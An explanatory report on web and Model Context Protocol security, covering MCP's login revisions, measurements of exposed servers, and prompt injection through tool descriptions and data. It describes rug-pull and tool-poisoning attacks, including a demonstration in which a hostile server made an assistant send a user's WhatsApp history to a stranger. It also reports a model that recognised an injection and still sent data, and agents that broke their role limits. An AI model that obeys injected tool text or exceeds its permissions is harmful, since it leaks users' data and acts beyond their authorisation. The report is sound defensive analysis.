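If a change breaks one company's product, its customers may switch to a competitor, so companies prefer to make such changes at the same time. In 2011 large websites turned on IPv6 on the same day, planning to turn it off that evening. Some found no problems and left it on. Browser makers had no similar plan to act together on third-party cookies.

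Running the old and new protocols side by side avoids a sudden break, but Thaler notes that it doubles the attack surface, because an attacker can pick the weaker one. During a longer overlap, more people may also deploy the old protocol, which makes it harder to remove.

A gentler method rescued Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets routers signal congestion without dropping data. When software makers began to deploy it in the early 2000s, some home routers crashed, and firewalls began to remove the signal or drop the data carrying it. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept the feature when clients requested it but did not request it themselves, which carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, by which time the danger to connections had fallen sharply.

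### Limits of the rule

The calculation adds up everyone's losses, but the people who decide do not bear all of them. Suppose a platform maker pays the whole cost of a retrofit but only a tenth of the other harm. With s at 0.2, its own K is 2 + 10 + 4.8 = 16.8, and p × q × K is about 1.7, below the 7 that early protection costs. The maker will wait, even though early protection would cost society less overall. The maker may also overstate D, because losing a user to an equally good rival is a loss to the maker but not to society.

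Anderson found this pattern in cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security. A standards body cannot assign legal liability as a court or government can, but it can ask who would suffer if its estimate of p were too low, and whether those people have any say in the decision.

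The probabilities are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the result. With s at 0.5, the rule favours waiting if p is 0.2 and early protection if p is 0.25, and two competent engineers could easily disagree by more than that. A company that wants to ship can also choose a low p and a high D to get the result it wants. It is more useful to work out the value at which the decision changes, then ask whether anyone would defend an estimate on the other side of it.

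The rule does not work for a threat that nobody has named. When working groups designed the web's early features, none could have estimated p for Spectre or q for a defence against it. A group can still estimate the chance that a successful protocol will face some serious, unforeseen attack. Experience with cookies, frames and cross-site requests suggests that this chance is high, but these examples may overstate it because they are famous partly for having been exploited. The group can prepare by limiting what each component may do, which reduces H, and by keeping extension points in use and planning for replacement, which raises s.

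## The Model Context Protocol, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 anyone designing a protocol could study what had happened to cookies and frames, whose own designers had no earlier web to learn from. Anthropic released MCP that November so that developers would not have to write a separate connection between every AI application and every outside service, and developers adopted it quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, four times the level at the start of that year. Automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so the figure is better evidence of growth than of the number of developers. Late in 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

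### How a tool call works

A host is the AI application that the user sees, such as the Claude desktop program or the code editor Cursor. A client inside the host manages the connection to a server, a separate program that offers tools. A tool is an action that the model can request, such as searching files or sending a message. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple format for asking another program to run a function.

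Suppose a user asks an assistant what their notes say about otters, and keeps the notes on their own computer. In the first version of MCP, the exchange went roughly like this:

1. The host starts the notes server as a program on the same computer. The client and server tell each other which protocol version and features they support.
2. The client sends the message `tools/list`. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
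3. The host passes this list to the model along with the user's question. The model picks a tool called "search" and fills in the word "otters".
4. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the input.
5. The server searches the notes and returns what it finds, and the model uses the results in its answer.

The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a malicious server can try to steer the model through the wording of its descriptions. This is a separate problem from deciding who may call the server.

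### A first release without a login

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that authentication and authorisation were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what the caller may do. The maintainers were considering ways to add both, and in the meantime clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

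The lack of a login was reasonable for a server on the user's own computer. The host starts the server itself and communicates with it through standard input and output, a direct channel that nobody else on the network can join. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* reports that early users downloaded servers and ran them this way. The server runs under the user's account and can already open the user's files, so a login would have added little. A malicious server could do a lot of damage, but so could any other program the user installed, and a login would not prevent it.

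But the first release also let clients reach servers over HTTP. It specified the message format without giving developers who put servers on the internet any rules for deciding who could send messages.

### March 2025: a standard login

The second version, in March 2025, added a login based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. OAuth lets a user give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over the password. For a remote file server, it works as follows:

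1. The client sends a request, and the server refuses it because it has no access token.
2. The client opens the user's browser at an authorisation server, which handles logins. It also sends a scrambled version of a random secret, and keeps the original.
3. The user logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client's return address with a one-time code.
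4. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

The secret in steps 2 and 4 is part of a method called PKCE, which makes a stolen code useless without the secret.

Without a standard login, developers could leave a remote server open, invent their own login, or give each user a long-lived key to paste into the client. Anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody notices and cancels it. An OAuth token can expire within minutes and permit only some actions.

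The March text of the Model Context Protocol (2025) still made authorisation optional, so a remote server with no login complied with the specification. Servers on the user's own computer were to take any passwords or keys from their local settings instead of using the specification's authorisation process.

The maintainers also faced a problem that OAuth had mostly avoided. Normally a developer registers an application with a login provider in advance and receives an identifier for it. An MCP client may connect to a server that its developer has never heard of, so the March text recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client registers itself, to spare users from doing it by hand. But the authorisation server may then accept whatever name and return address a stranger submits.

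### June 2025: tokens for a single recipient

In the March text's main example, the MCP server acted as its own authorisation server, so the developer of a small tool might also have to run a login system. The June text of the Model Context Protocol (2025) separated the two jobs. The MCP server now only checks tokens, and it publishes a document identifying the authorisation server for clients to use.

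The June version also restricted where a token works. Suppose a company's file server and a travel-booking server both accept tokens from the same authorisation server, and an attacker controls the travel server. When an employee books a trip, the attacker receives a genuine token and presents it to the file server. If the file server checks only that the token is genuine, it gives the attacker the employee's files. Under the June rules, the client must name the intended server when it requests a token, the authorisation server can write that name into the token, and each server must reject tokens meant for another.

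A server must not pass a client's token on to another service either. If the file server forwarded the employee's token to a storage company, the storage company might assume the file server had already checked the request. The file server must get its own token for the storage company.

These rules address a version of the problem with Hardy's compiler. A token with no named recipient shows that the user approved a server without showing which one. Naming the recipient supplies that information, but the check does not stop an attacker who tricks the model into misusing the right token at the right server.

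The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) applies the term "confused deputy" to attacks on proxy servers, which connect users to another company's service. A proxy may use a single identity at that company for all its users. An attacker can register a client with the proxy and send a victim a login link. If the victim has used the proxy before, the company may remember the earlier approval and not ask again, and the attacker receives the authorization code. The June rules therefore require such a proxy to ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

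*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler failure. A user logs in once, and the server stores the permission and applies it to requests from anyone else who can reach the server, so an attacker does not need to steal a password or token. Huang and colleagues blame the developers who wrote these servers, because MCP allows servers to reuse a stored permission but does not specify whose requests it should cover. That omission could also be considered a flaw in the specification.

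### November 2025: identifying unfamiliar clients

The fourth version recommended client ID metadata documents for identifying unfamiliar clients. The client's identifier is a web address, where the authorisation server fetches a document that describes the client and lists its return addresses. Attackers can still publish documents for their own programs, but to send a well-known assistant's authorisation codes to a new address, they would have to alter a file on the assistant maker's website.

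*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that the document identifies a client but does not authenticate a particular running instance, so the authorisation server still has to decide whether to trust it. Another program on the user's computer could claim the assistant's identity and wait for the authorisation code at a local return address. The specification calls for authorisation servers to warn users when a client has only local return addresses.

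The November changes to the Model Context Protocol also let a client start with a narrow permission, such as reading one folder, and ask for more when the server refuses a request. The maintainers clarified that a server must reject an HTTP request if the browser's Origin header names an unacceptable site. By then, hostile web pages had been sending requests to devices behind routers for well over a decade.

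### July 2026: issuer checks and the end of sessions

An MCP client may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and one of them may be hostile. The maintainers were concerned about the mix-up attack, in which a client sends one server's code to another:

1. A user connects the client to a hostile MCP server, which names a hostile authorisation server.
2. The client sends the user's browser there, and the attacker redirects it to the real login page of the user's company.
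3. The user approves the request, and the company's authorisation server returns a code to the client.
4. The client believes that the code came from the hostile authorisation server and sends it there, together with the PKCE secret. The attacker can now exchange both for a token.

PKCE does not help, because the client itself hands over the secret. The remedy is for the authorisation server to name itself in the `iss` (issuer) field of its reply. At step 4 the client sees the company's name where it expected the attacker's, and stops. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients must check the field when it is present, but authorisation servers are only advised to include it. The maintainers expect a later version to require clients to reject replies without it. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate, so that they never present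 one server's credentials to another.

The same version deprecated dynamic client registration, sixteen months after the March text recommended it. Clients can still use it with authorisation servers that do not support metadata documents.

The largest change was the removal of sessions. Under the previous version, a client first exchanged opening messages with the server, which could then give it a session identifier to repeat in every later request. Now each request carries the protocol version and the client's details, so the client can send `tools/call` without an opening exchange. The maintainers said in the release candidate announcement that the change was meant to help handle more traffic (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A large service runs many copies of its server, and sessions either tied each client to one copy or required all the copies to share a session store.

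Removing sessions also removes an identifier that an attacker could steal to pose as the client, although the maintainers did not give this as their reason. A shop's server still has to keep track of the customer's basket between calls. The maintainers suggest that it create a label such as `basket_id`, which the model passes back on later calls. Any text the model handles may leak, so the server also has to check the user's token. If it accepted the label alone as proof of identity, an attacker who obtained the label could pose as the user.

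### What developers put online

The largest measurement of remote MCP servers is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index machines on the internet, sent each one an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were real MCP servers.

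| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who found it could read more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The search engines may miss servers on private networks or behind large content-delivery services, so the shares describe the MCP servers that are easiest to find.

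Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. At 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address, so an attacker could register one under a trusted name, send a victim the login link and collect the authorization code when the victim approved the login. PKCE should have prevented some code thefts, but 81 servers accepted logins without it or with a weak form. At 72, the approval page did not show where the code would go.

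The 119 servers are not representative of all OAuth servers. The researchers could automatically test only servers that offered dynamic client registration, the feature with the most common flaw, and they had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls. Not every flaw lets an attacker take over an account. Still, nine of the vulnerabilities were serious enough to receive entries in the public CVE catalogue, and seven of those involved registration with a malicious return address.

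In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 servers for *Exposed by Design* (2026) and found no OAuth on 91.8% of them, though a server without OAuth may still require a key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Some of the gap may be because Padilla, an independent researcher, searched different sources, including code repositories and hosting services for hobby projects. Of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so many were probably short-lived experiments.

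The most recent figures come from *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, the researchers tried to connect without credentials to a random 1,000 of the remote servers listed in the official MCP registry, which is public. They completed a basic MCP exchange with 549. Another 275 refused them for lack of a login, and the rest were unreachable or gave other errors. The researchers did not call any tools, so some of the 549 may require a login when a tool is called.

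A small study suggests that the hosting company's default matters more than the individual developer's choice. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers. Of the 56 on Smithery, a commercial platform that puts a login in front of every server it hosts, 53 required a login and none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open. Careful developers may prefer Smithery, which could explain part of the difference. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, but they were probably made later, because one of the study's two sources, the official registry, opened in preview only that September. Still, a platform's default protects developers who never think about security, as browser makers' defaults eventually did for neglected websites. But a login also stops outsiders from inspecting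 a server's tool descriptions for hostile text.

### The NSA's assessment

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency issued guidance for organisations adopting MCP. The guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), compares the protocol to early web protocols because both began with a "flexible and underspecified design" that left developers free to build as they liked but unsure how to do so safely. Its main criticism is that adoption outpaced security. MCP does not define how to tie a session to an identity, and many servers cannot distinguish a user who may read records from one who may delete them. A server can also change what it does after a user approves it, without asking again.

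The NSA quotes the maintainers' documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." That is literally true of any protocol, since a specification cannot make a server check a token, just as the IETF could not make Netscape block third-party cookies. But a specification can define compliance, and clients can refuse to work with servers that don't comply. Browsers did this when they limited new features to pages loaded over HTTPS.

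The maintainers object on practical grounds to requiring a login everywhere, because a server that reports the weather has no need to identify its callers. A rule could have required such servers to declare themselves public. Clients could then have refused any remote server that neither asked for a login nor made the declaration, and a developer who had forgotten the login would have noticed on the first test.

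The guidance is a little too harsh in one place, where it treats the expiry and replacement of tokens as merely recommended. The June 2025 text already required authorisation servers to replace the long-lived refresh tokens of clients that cannot store a secret securely, which include most desktop assistants. The guidance gives organisations mostly conventional advice: to run servers locally when they handle private data, restrict what each tool can reach, log every call and scan the network for unapproved servers.

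Individual approvals also posed a problem for large companies, which wanted to control their employees' access centrally. In March 2026, the security firm Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare*, sponsored by the access-management company Teleport, still described login for businesses as a work in progress. A few months later, the maintainers gave stable status to an extension that lets a company grant access to servers through its existing login system.

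### Quick correction or forgotten lessons

MCP's history can support the case for shipping first. The original design suited the local programs that most people were running, and it spread. The maintainers added a login four months after the release and restricted tokens to one recipient three months after that. Cookies, by contrast, had been in use for more than 25 years when Chrome changed how it treats them by default in 2020. The maintainers also learned from use. Within three months of adding the login, they dropped the assumption that each server would run its own, and they later abandoned the registration method they had first recommended. If they had insisted on a complete security design in 2024, they might have made the same mistakes and found them harder to undo.

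Some of the necessary tools were also unfinished. The IETF did not publish its standard for telling a client which authorisation server to use until 2025, and logins between programs whose developers had never heard of each other were still unusual.

On the other reading, these risks and the defenses against them were already known in 2024. It took no new research to see that a stranger could use an internet server that required no login. The IETF had published the method for naming a token's recipient in 2020 and the issuer check in 2022.

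| Missing protection | What was known in November 2024 | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| Login for remote servers | A basic rule of web security | Added OAuth in March 2025, as an option |
| Tokens limited to one server | IETF standard from 2020 | Required the check in June 2025, for servers that use OAuth |
| Issuer check | IETF standard from 2022 | Required clients to check in July 2026, if the issuer is named |
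| Renewed consent as an agent's task changes | Little experience with autonomous programs | Allowed permissions to grow in steps from November 2025 |

Every threat in the table was technically speculative, since nobody had attacked a protocol that did not yet exist. But the first three had close precedents and known defences, so a designer could have set both p and q high. D would have been low if the requirement had applied only to remote servers, because the local servers that drove early adoption would have been exempt. The rule for a single threat therefore favours protecting remote servers from the start.

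The specification also improved faster than the servers did. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the flaws to developers who built the minimum needed to connect while the rules were still changing, and left out checks such as PKCE. Others never added a login. Even after four revisions this protection was optional, so a developer could publish a server without a login and still comply with the specification.

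The maintainers have a better defence on the last row. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records a user's consent once, while an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. In 2024 nobody had a tested way to tell whether the user would still agree. Tested ways to deal with hostile instructions in tool descriptions were also largely lacking, although researchers had already tricked other AI applications by planting text in material the applications read.

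## Instructions hidden in tool data, 2022 to 2026

Even a perfect login would leave MCP users open to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as data. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. The email server checks the user's token and returns the right messages, but one of them, from a stranger, asks the assistant to forward the rest of the mailbox. If the model complies, the stranger gets the mail, although the server is not malicious and every authorisation check has passed. Researchers call prompt injection indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or tool result instead of coming from the person using the model.

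### Why a protocol field cannot decide which text to obey

A host prepares the model's input and acts on its output roughly as follows:

1. It gathers its own instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls.
2. It joins them into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, with markers between the parts.
3. The model continues the sequence, and the continuation may include a request to call a tool.
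4. The host carries out the call.

Developers train models to give the user's request more weight than a tool's result, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in step 3 enforces. Browser makers solved a similar problem by replacing JSONP, whose replies ran as code, with CORS, whose replies are plain data. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, says models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". If MCP added a field that marked a result as untrusted, the host could act on it, but the model would receive it only as more text in the sequence.

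Agents are therefore easily confused deputies, and they have been gaining permissions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of 177,436 MCP tools. The share of tools that could change something outside the conversation, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### Whether the threat was speculative in 2024

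| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Willison names prompt injection | September 2022 |
| Greshake and colleagues describe the indirect form | 2023 |
| Anthropic releases MCP | November 2024 |
| Invariant Labs, a security company, shows that tool descriptions can mislead agents | April 2025 |
| Check Point, another security company, reports a sharp rise in attempts | July 2026 |
| Default changes | Not by July 2026, in any of 12 popular agent frameworks |

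The bibliography of *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, dates Willison's post to 12 September 2022, more than two years before MCP. Greshake and colleagues then showed that text an application fetches from outside can override its developers' instructions. MCP later made such applications easier to build.

There is clearer evidence that hidden instructions are dangerous than that they have caused harm. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These detections count attempts, and some of the growth may reflect better detection. In August, the Russian trade-press article *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026) reported what it called the world's first attack in which one AI agent recruited another. The attack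 nearly compromised a Google code repository.

When MCP shipped, researchers had already named the threat of instructions hidden in tool data and demonstrated it on similar applications. It was speculative only in that nobody could yet have attacked MCP itself. A precedent usually gives designers a defence to copy, as it did with logins, but in this case nobody had a reliable way to stop a model from following hostile text.

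Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), which Anthropic published at launch, left host makers to deal with instructions hidden in tool data. It required hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and warned that calling a tool amounts to running arbitrary code. Its overview did not mention prompt injection, though Embrace The Red's *MCP* (2025), a security researcher's post, credits Anthropic with discussing the risk in several other parts of the documentation.

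In the rule for a single threat, p was high in 2024 but q, the chance that an early measure would work, was low. With K at 60 and protection costing 7, as in the earlier example, even a p of 0.9 does not justify a measure with a q of 0.1, since p × q × K is only 5.4. The rule does justify narrower protections. For example, checking that a tool's description had not changed since the user approved it took little work, and software makers had long used similar checks on downloads.

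### Misplaced trust

The attacks that researchers have described since 2025 abuse several kinds of trust.

A server can change a tool's description after a user has approved the tool. Willison discussed this in April 2025 under the name "rug pull". The MCP specification requires consent before a call, but consent to the old description is little evidence that the user would accept the new one.

An agent also trusts every server's description equally, so one server can influence how the agent uses another's tools. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a server that offered a random fact of the day changed its description, which made an assistant send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through the legitimate WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so the attacker did not need approval for the malicious one.

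Agents that delegate work may trust one another too much. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents pass tasks to each other. In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, Syed (2026) points out that the second agent inherits the first one's trust. If hostile text has misled the first agent, the second may negotiate with an outside company in the first one's name. This could happen even if each protocol worked as specified. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, found that the design of Agora, another agent protocol, assumes that all participants cooperate and has no explicit threat model.

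Some servers trust the agents that call them and fetch any address an agent supplies without checking where it leads. Anyone who can steer the agent can then use the server to reach a company's internal systems. Syed, whom the press calls Syed Anas Mohiuddin, looked for servers with this flaw. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, published in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported that five organisations had fixed it after hearing from Syed, including France's digital directorate and an Indonesian city government. Google's flaw received a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The five cases support Syed's prediction in May that teams with no code in common would make the same mistake, but nobody can work out how common it is without knowing how many servers he examined.

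Agents can also be exploited without hidden text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that did not check whether a click came from the user. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail. Clickjacking had exploited the same assumption, that a click reflects what the user wants.

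Kale warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that injected text could also expose labels such as `basket_id`, which is another reason for servers to check the user's token.

### How far the same-origin comparison goes

An MCP host opens a separate connection to each server, and no server can read another's messages directly. This separation ends when the host puts all the servers' text into one context. A tool description can then influence everything the agent does with the user's permissions, much as a script imported from another company can influence everything a web page does.

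This suggests a same-origin policy for agents, under which text from one server could not affect calls to another. Part of the idea carries over well. Anbiaee and colleagues criticise MCP for not requiring a check that ties each tool to its provider, so an agent connected to several servers may run the wrong server's tool. MCP clients could address this by including the server's identity in every tool's name, as browsers include the host in the origin.

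An origin shows which server delivered a text, but the danger depends on who wrote it. Barth gives the example of a university that puts all its students' pages on one host, so they share an origin. An email server has the same problem, except that it carries text from anyone in the world. Users also want an assistant to combine data from different servers. Someone who asks it to put a meeting from an email into a calendar wants text from one server to determine a call to another. Browsers could forbid most reading between sites and make exceptions later, but an assistant with that rule would be useless for much of its work.

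Enforcement also differs. A browser can compare two origins exactly, but once a model has read a hostile paragraph, nobody can reliably tell which of its later decisions the paragraph influenced. The host can only treat everything the model does afterwards as suspect.

### How often the attacks work

| Study, all from 2026 | What the researchers tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| COPEX | Nine models in the same agent program, 3,375 trials | 58.3% to 71.4%, depending on where the text entered |
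| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models, 12 frameworks, 45 hostile scenarios | 22.9% |
| Nandy | One system of six agents, 14 kinds of attack | 31.2%, or 4.2% with four defences |

These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and attacks. *COPEX* (2026) varied only the model and found that text in tool descriptions and replies worked about as well as text in the user's prompt, or better.

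Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested whether frameworks, the ready-made code developers use to build agents, offer any protection. In July 2026 they connected each combination of framework and model to an honest server and a hostile one, planted a secret file, and gave the agent a harmless task. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent issued the harmful call or contacted the attacker's machine, whereas earlier benchmarks had mostly counted what the model intended to do. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 completed tests. The secret reached the attacker's machine in 255, fewer than 3% of all tests. This percentage understates the danger because many of the other calls went to the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call but did not send anything onward.

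The model made far more difference than the framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. Nine of the 12 configurations fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, including one that called OpenAI's interface with no framework. The AG2 framework had the lowest rate of the 12, 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed outgoing calls of any harmful kind.

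More capable models do not necessarily resist injected instructions better. Anthropic's three newest models all failed less than 2% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones, but Mistral's Large 3 failed about twice as often as Large 2. *INFUSE* (2026), which ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models doing long tasks, also found that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten tests, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training and would do worse against new ones.

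Changing the developer's instructions to the model was the best single defence in INFUSE, though it made some models less useful. Safety filters built for chatbots did poorly at spotting hostile text in files and tool results.

### Fixing and signing tool definitions

The simplest protocol measure would prevent silent changes:

1. When the user approves a server, the client stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and inputs.
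2. The next time the server lists its tools, the client computes the fingerprints again.
3. If one differs, the client shows the user what changed before the model sees the new text.

A digital signature would also prove who published the definition. ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, ties definitions to their publishers through OAuth. None of the 12 frameworks compared definitions, although the check would take almost no time because they requested the list at most once a session.

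This measure should work well against changes made after approval, if users read the notice. It does not protect against a description that was hostile from the start, or against instructions hidden in a stranger's email. There is little direct evidence of its effect, because only one of the three benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compared covers such changes, and only partly. They also found that none of 12 existing defences covered more than 34% of the threats they listed. Their own combination of measures covers 91%, but that is the share of threats it should address in theory, not the share of attacks it stopped.

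Shaikh and Montaruli tested a related defence, a scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length in descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of which only recommended another tool on the same server. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block attempts to impersonate a legitimate tool and lowered its attack rate to 16.6%.

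### Labelling tools and data

Since March 2025, MCP has let servers label their tools, for instance as read-only or as dealing with outside parties. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) describe these labels as hints, which clients must not trust unless they trust the server. A client should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, though clients vary in how strictly they do so.

During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. A hostile server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. P3P's privacy policies had the same weakness. But labels are more useful when a trustworthy server carries untrustworthy text. The developer of an email server, for example, has no reason to hide that email comes from strangers.

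The labels would be meant to help spot dangerous combinations of tools. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out, because an agent with all three can leak the data. If labels showed which tools supplied which of the three, a host could let the agent read a stranger's email and then require approval before it sent anything. Willison (2025) also reported a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg, which colours a tool red if it brings in untrusted text and blue if it can take a critical action, with the aim of keeping red and blue tools apart.

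In March 2026 five proposals for new labels were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI, which had run into gaps while using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A July copy of the MCP documentation still listed trust labels as drafts, and whether to label results as well as tools as an open question. Developers can already attach their own labels through an extension field called `_meta`, but other people's clients will ignore them. Carpenter and colleagues warned about this problem with security extensions. Use of the existing labels is also patchy. About 17% of users have adopted GitHub's read-only mode, the closest product in wide use.

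### Separate contexts and fixed plans

A host could give each server its own context, with a separate model that sees only that server's text and passes on limited results. The hostile fact-of-the-day server could then neither see WhatsApp nor instruct the model that uses it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) offers some evidence from a test system of six agents that already work separately. Limiting each agent's tools to its role eliminated attacks that tried to gain extra permissions. Cleaning text at the boundaries between agents cut indirect injection by 78%, and signed messages that recorded their source cut injection between agents by 91%. Despite written instructions to stay within their roles, 67% of the agents had still broken at least one limit.

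With all of Nandy's defences in place, 4.2% of attacks still worked. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. Separate contexts also limit what an assistant can do, and they create new messages between agents that also need protection.

A stricter design keeps untrusted text from choosing actions. If a user asks an assistant to send the latest meeting notes to Anna, the host can settle the action and the recipient before the model opens the notes. A sentence in the notes that names another recipient then can't change where they go, though it could still distort a summary of them. Researchers have published many variants since 2024. Some record where each piece of data came from and check it before a call, and *SPILLWAY* (2026) handles the choice of an action's target separately from the cleaning of text. The approach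 suits tasks that the user can specify in advance, but it is poorly suited to requests like "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the email has to determine the action. Fixed tests may also overstate how well any of these designs works, and *SPILLWAY* cites a paper titled *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

### Whether the protocol is the right place

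Many developers think these protections belong in applications. The MCP maintainers argue that a tool's risk depends on what else the user has connected, and a message from one server cannot show that. For example, a tool that searches email is harmless until the agent can also send what it finds. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) wherever someone needs a guarantee.

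Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four software makers, which gave similar answers and rejected all five. The team behind MCP's development kit wrote that "the protection against rug-pulls is host-side review of tool calls". LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expected users to vet servers as they would any other outside service.

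Each answer is reasonable for its own software, but together they leave the model and the user to deal with hostile text. Users can hardly vet a server whose description may later change. Syed writes that MCP has no binding security requirements. This is slightly too strong, since MCP has rules on tokens, but it is nearly true for hostile text.

Web security relies on both protocols and applications. Browsers, not HTTP, enforce the same-origin policy, but they can do so only because every request involves a scheme, host and port. Similarly, CORS works because a server can state its permission in a header that every browser understands. An MCP host application likewise needs to know which server supplied a tool, whether the tool's definition has changed and whether a result contains text from strangers. MCP could standardise this information, though that would not guarantee that any model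 will handle it safely.

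## How fixed agent protocols are at the end of 2026

MCP's maintainers could still require logins for remote servers or standardise labels for untrusted text, but only if they can change software that other people have already built. They published five versions of the specification between November 2024 and July 2026, with substantial changes, while use of the protocol grew quickly. But a new version does not update a server that somebody set up in 2025 and no longer maintains.

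### Breaking changes in a growing protocol

In March 2025 the maintainers added batching, which let a program send several JSON-RPC messages together. They removed it in the next version, 84 days later, without a warning period. They were evidently willing to drop a mistake early, much as browser makers disabled shared memory within days of the Spectre disclosure. But few developers could have come to depend on batching in that time, so its removal is little evidence of how the maintainers would treat a heavily used feature.

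July 2026 was a harder test. The official software development kits (SDKs) were by then in heavy use, and the maintainers changed the form of every remote request. Besides the end of sessions, the release candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) included several smaller changes that could break working software:

- A remote client has to repeat the operation and the tool's name in HTTP headers, and servers reject a request if the headers and the body disagree.
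- A server may put a question to the user only while it is handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions merely recommended this.
- Tasks, an experimental feature for long-running work, moved out of the core specification and now uses different messages. Developers who had built on the November 2025 version had to migrate.

Official SDKs generate these messages, so a few SDK teams could do much of the updating for the developers who use them. The maintainers froze the text on 21 May, ten weeks before the release, and expected the teams behind the highest-rated SDKs to add support in that time.

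An SDK release reaches a server only when the server's developer installs it, whereas browsers update automatically. Even Anthropic was still rolling out support across its own products on the day of the release.

### Old versions that still answer

A client has to keep supporting older versions of MCP to reach older servers. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, companies with large MCP products called indefinite support "corrosive tech debt", according to *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026). The maintainers warn in their design principles that removing anything from the specification is "nearly impossible".

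Batching is a counterexample to that principle, but HTTP+SSE, an early method of connecting to remote servers, supports it. By April 2026 the maintainers had been calling HTTP+SSE deprecated for well over a year but had not set a date for removing it, and developers were publicly asking when they would.

Abandoned servers make the protocol harder to change only if they still work, because their users will blame a client that drops support for them. Padilla's tests suggest that many abandoned servers vanish within days.

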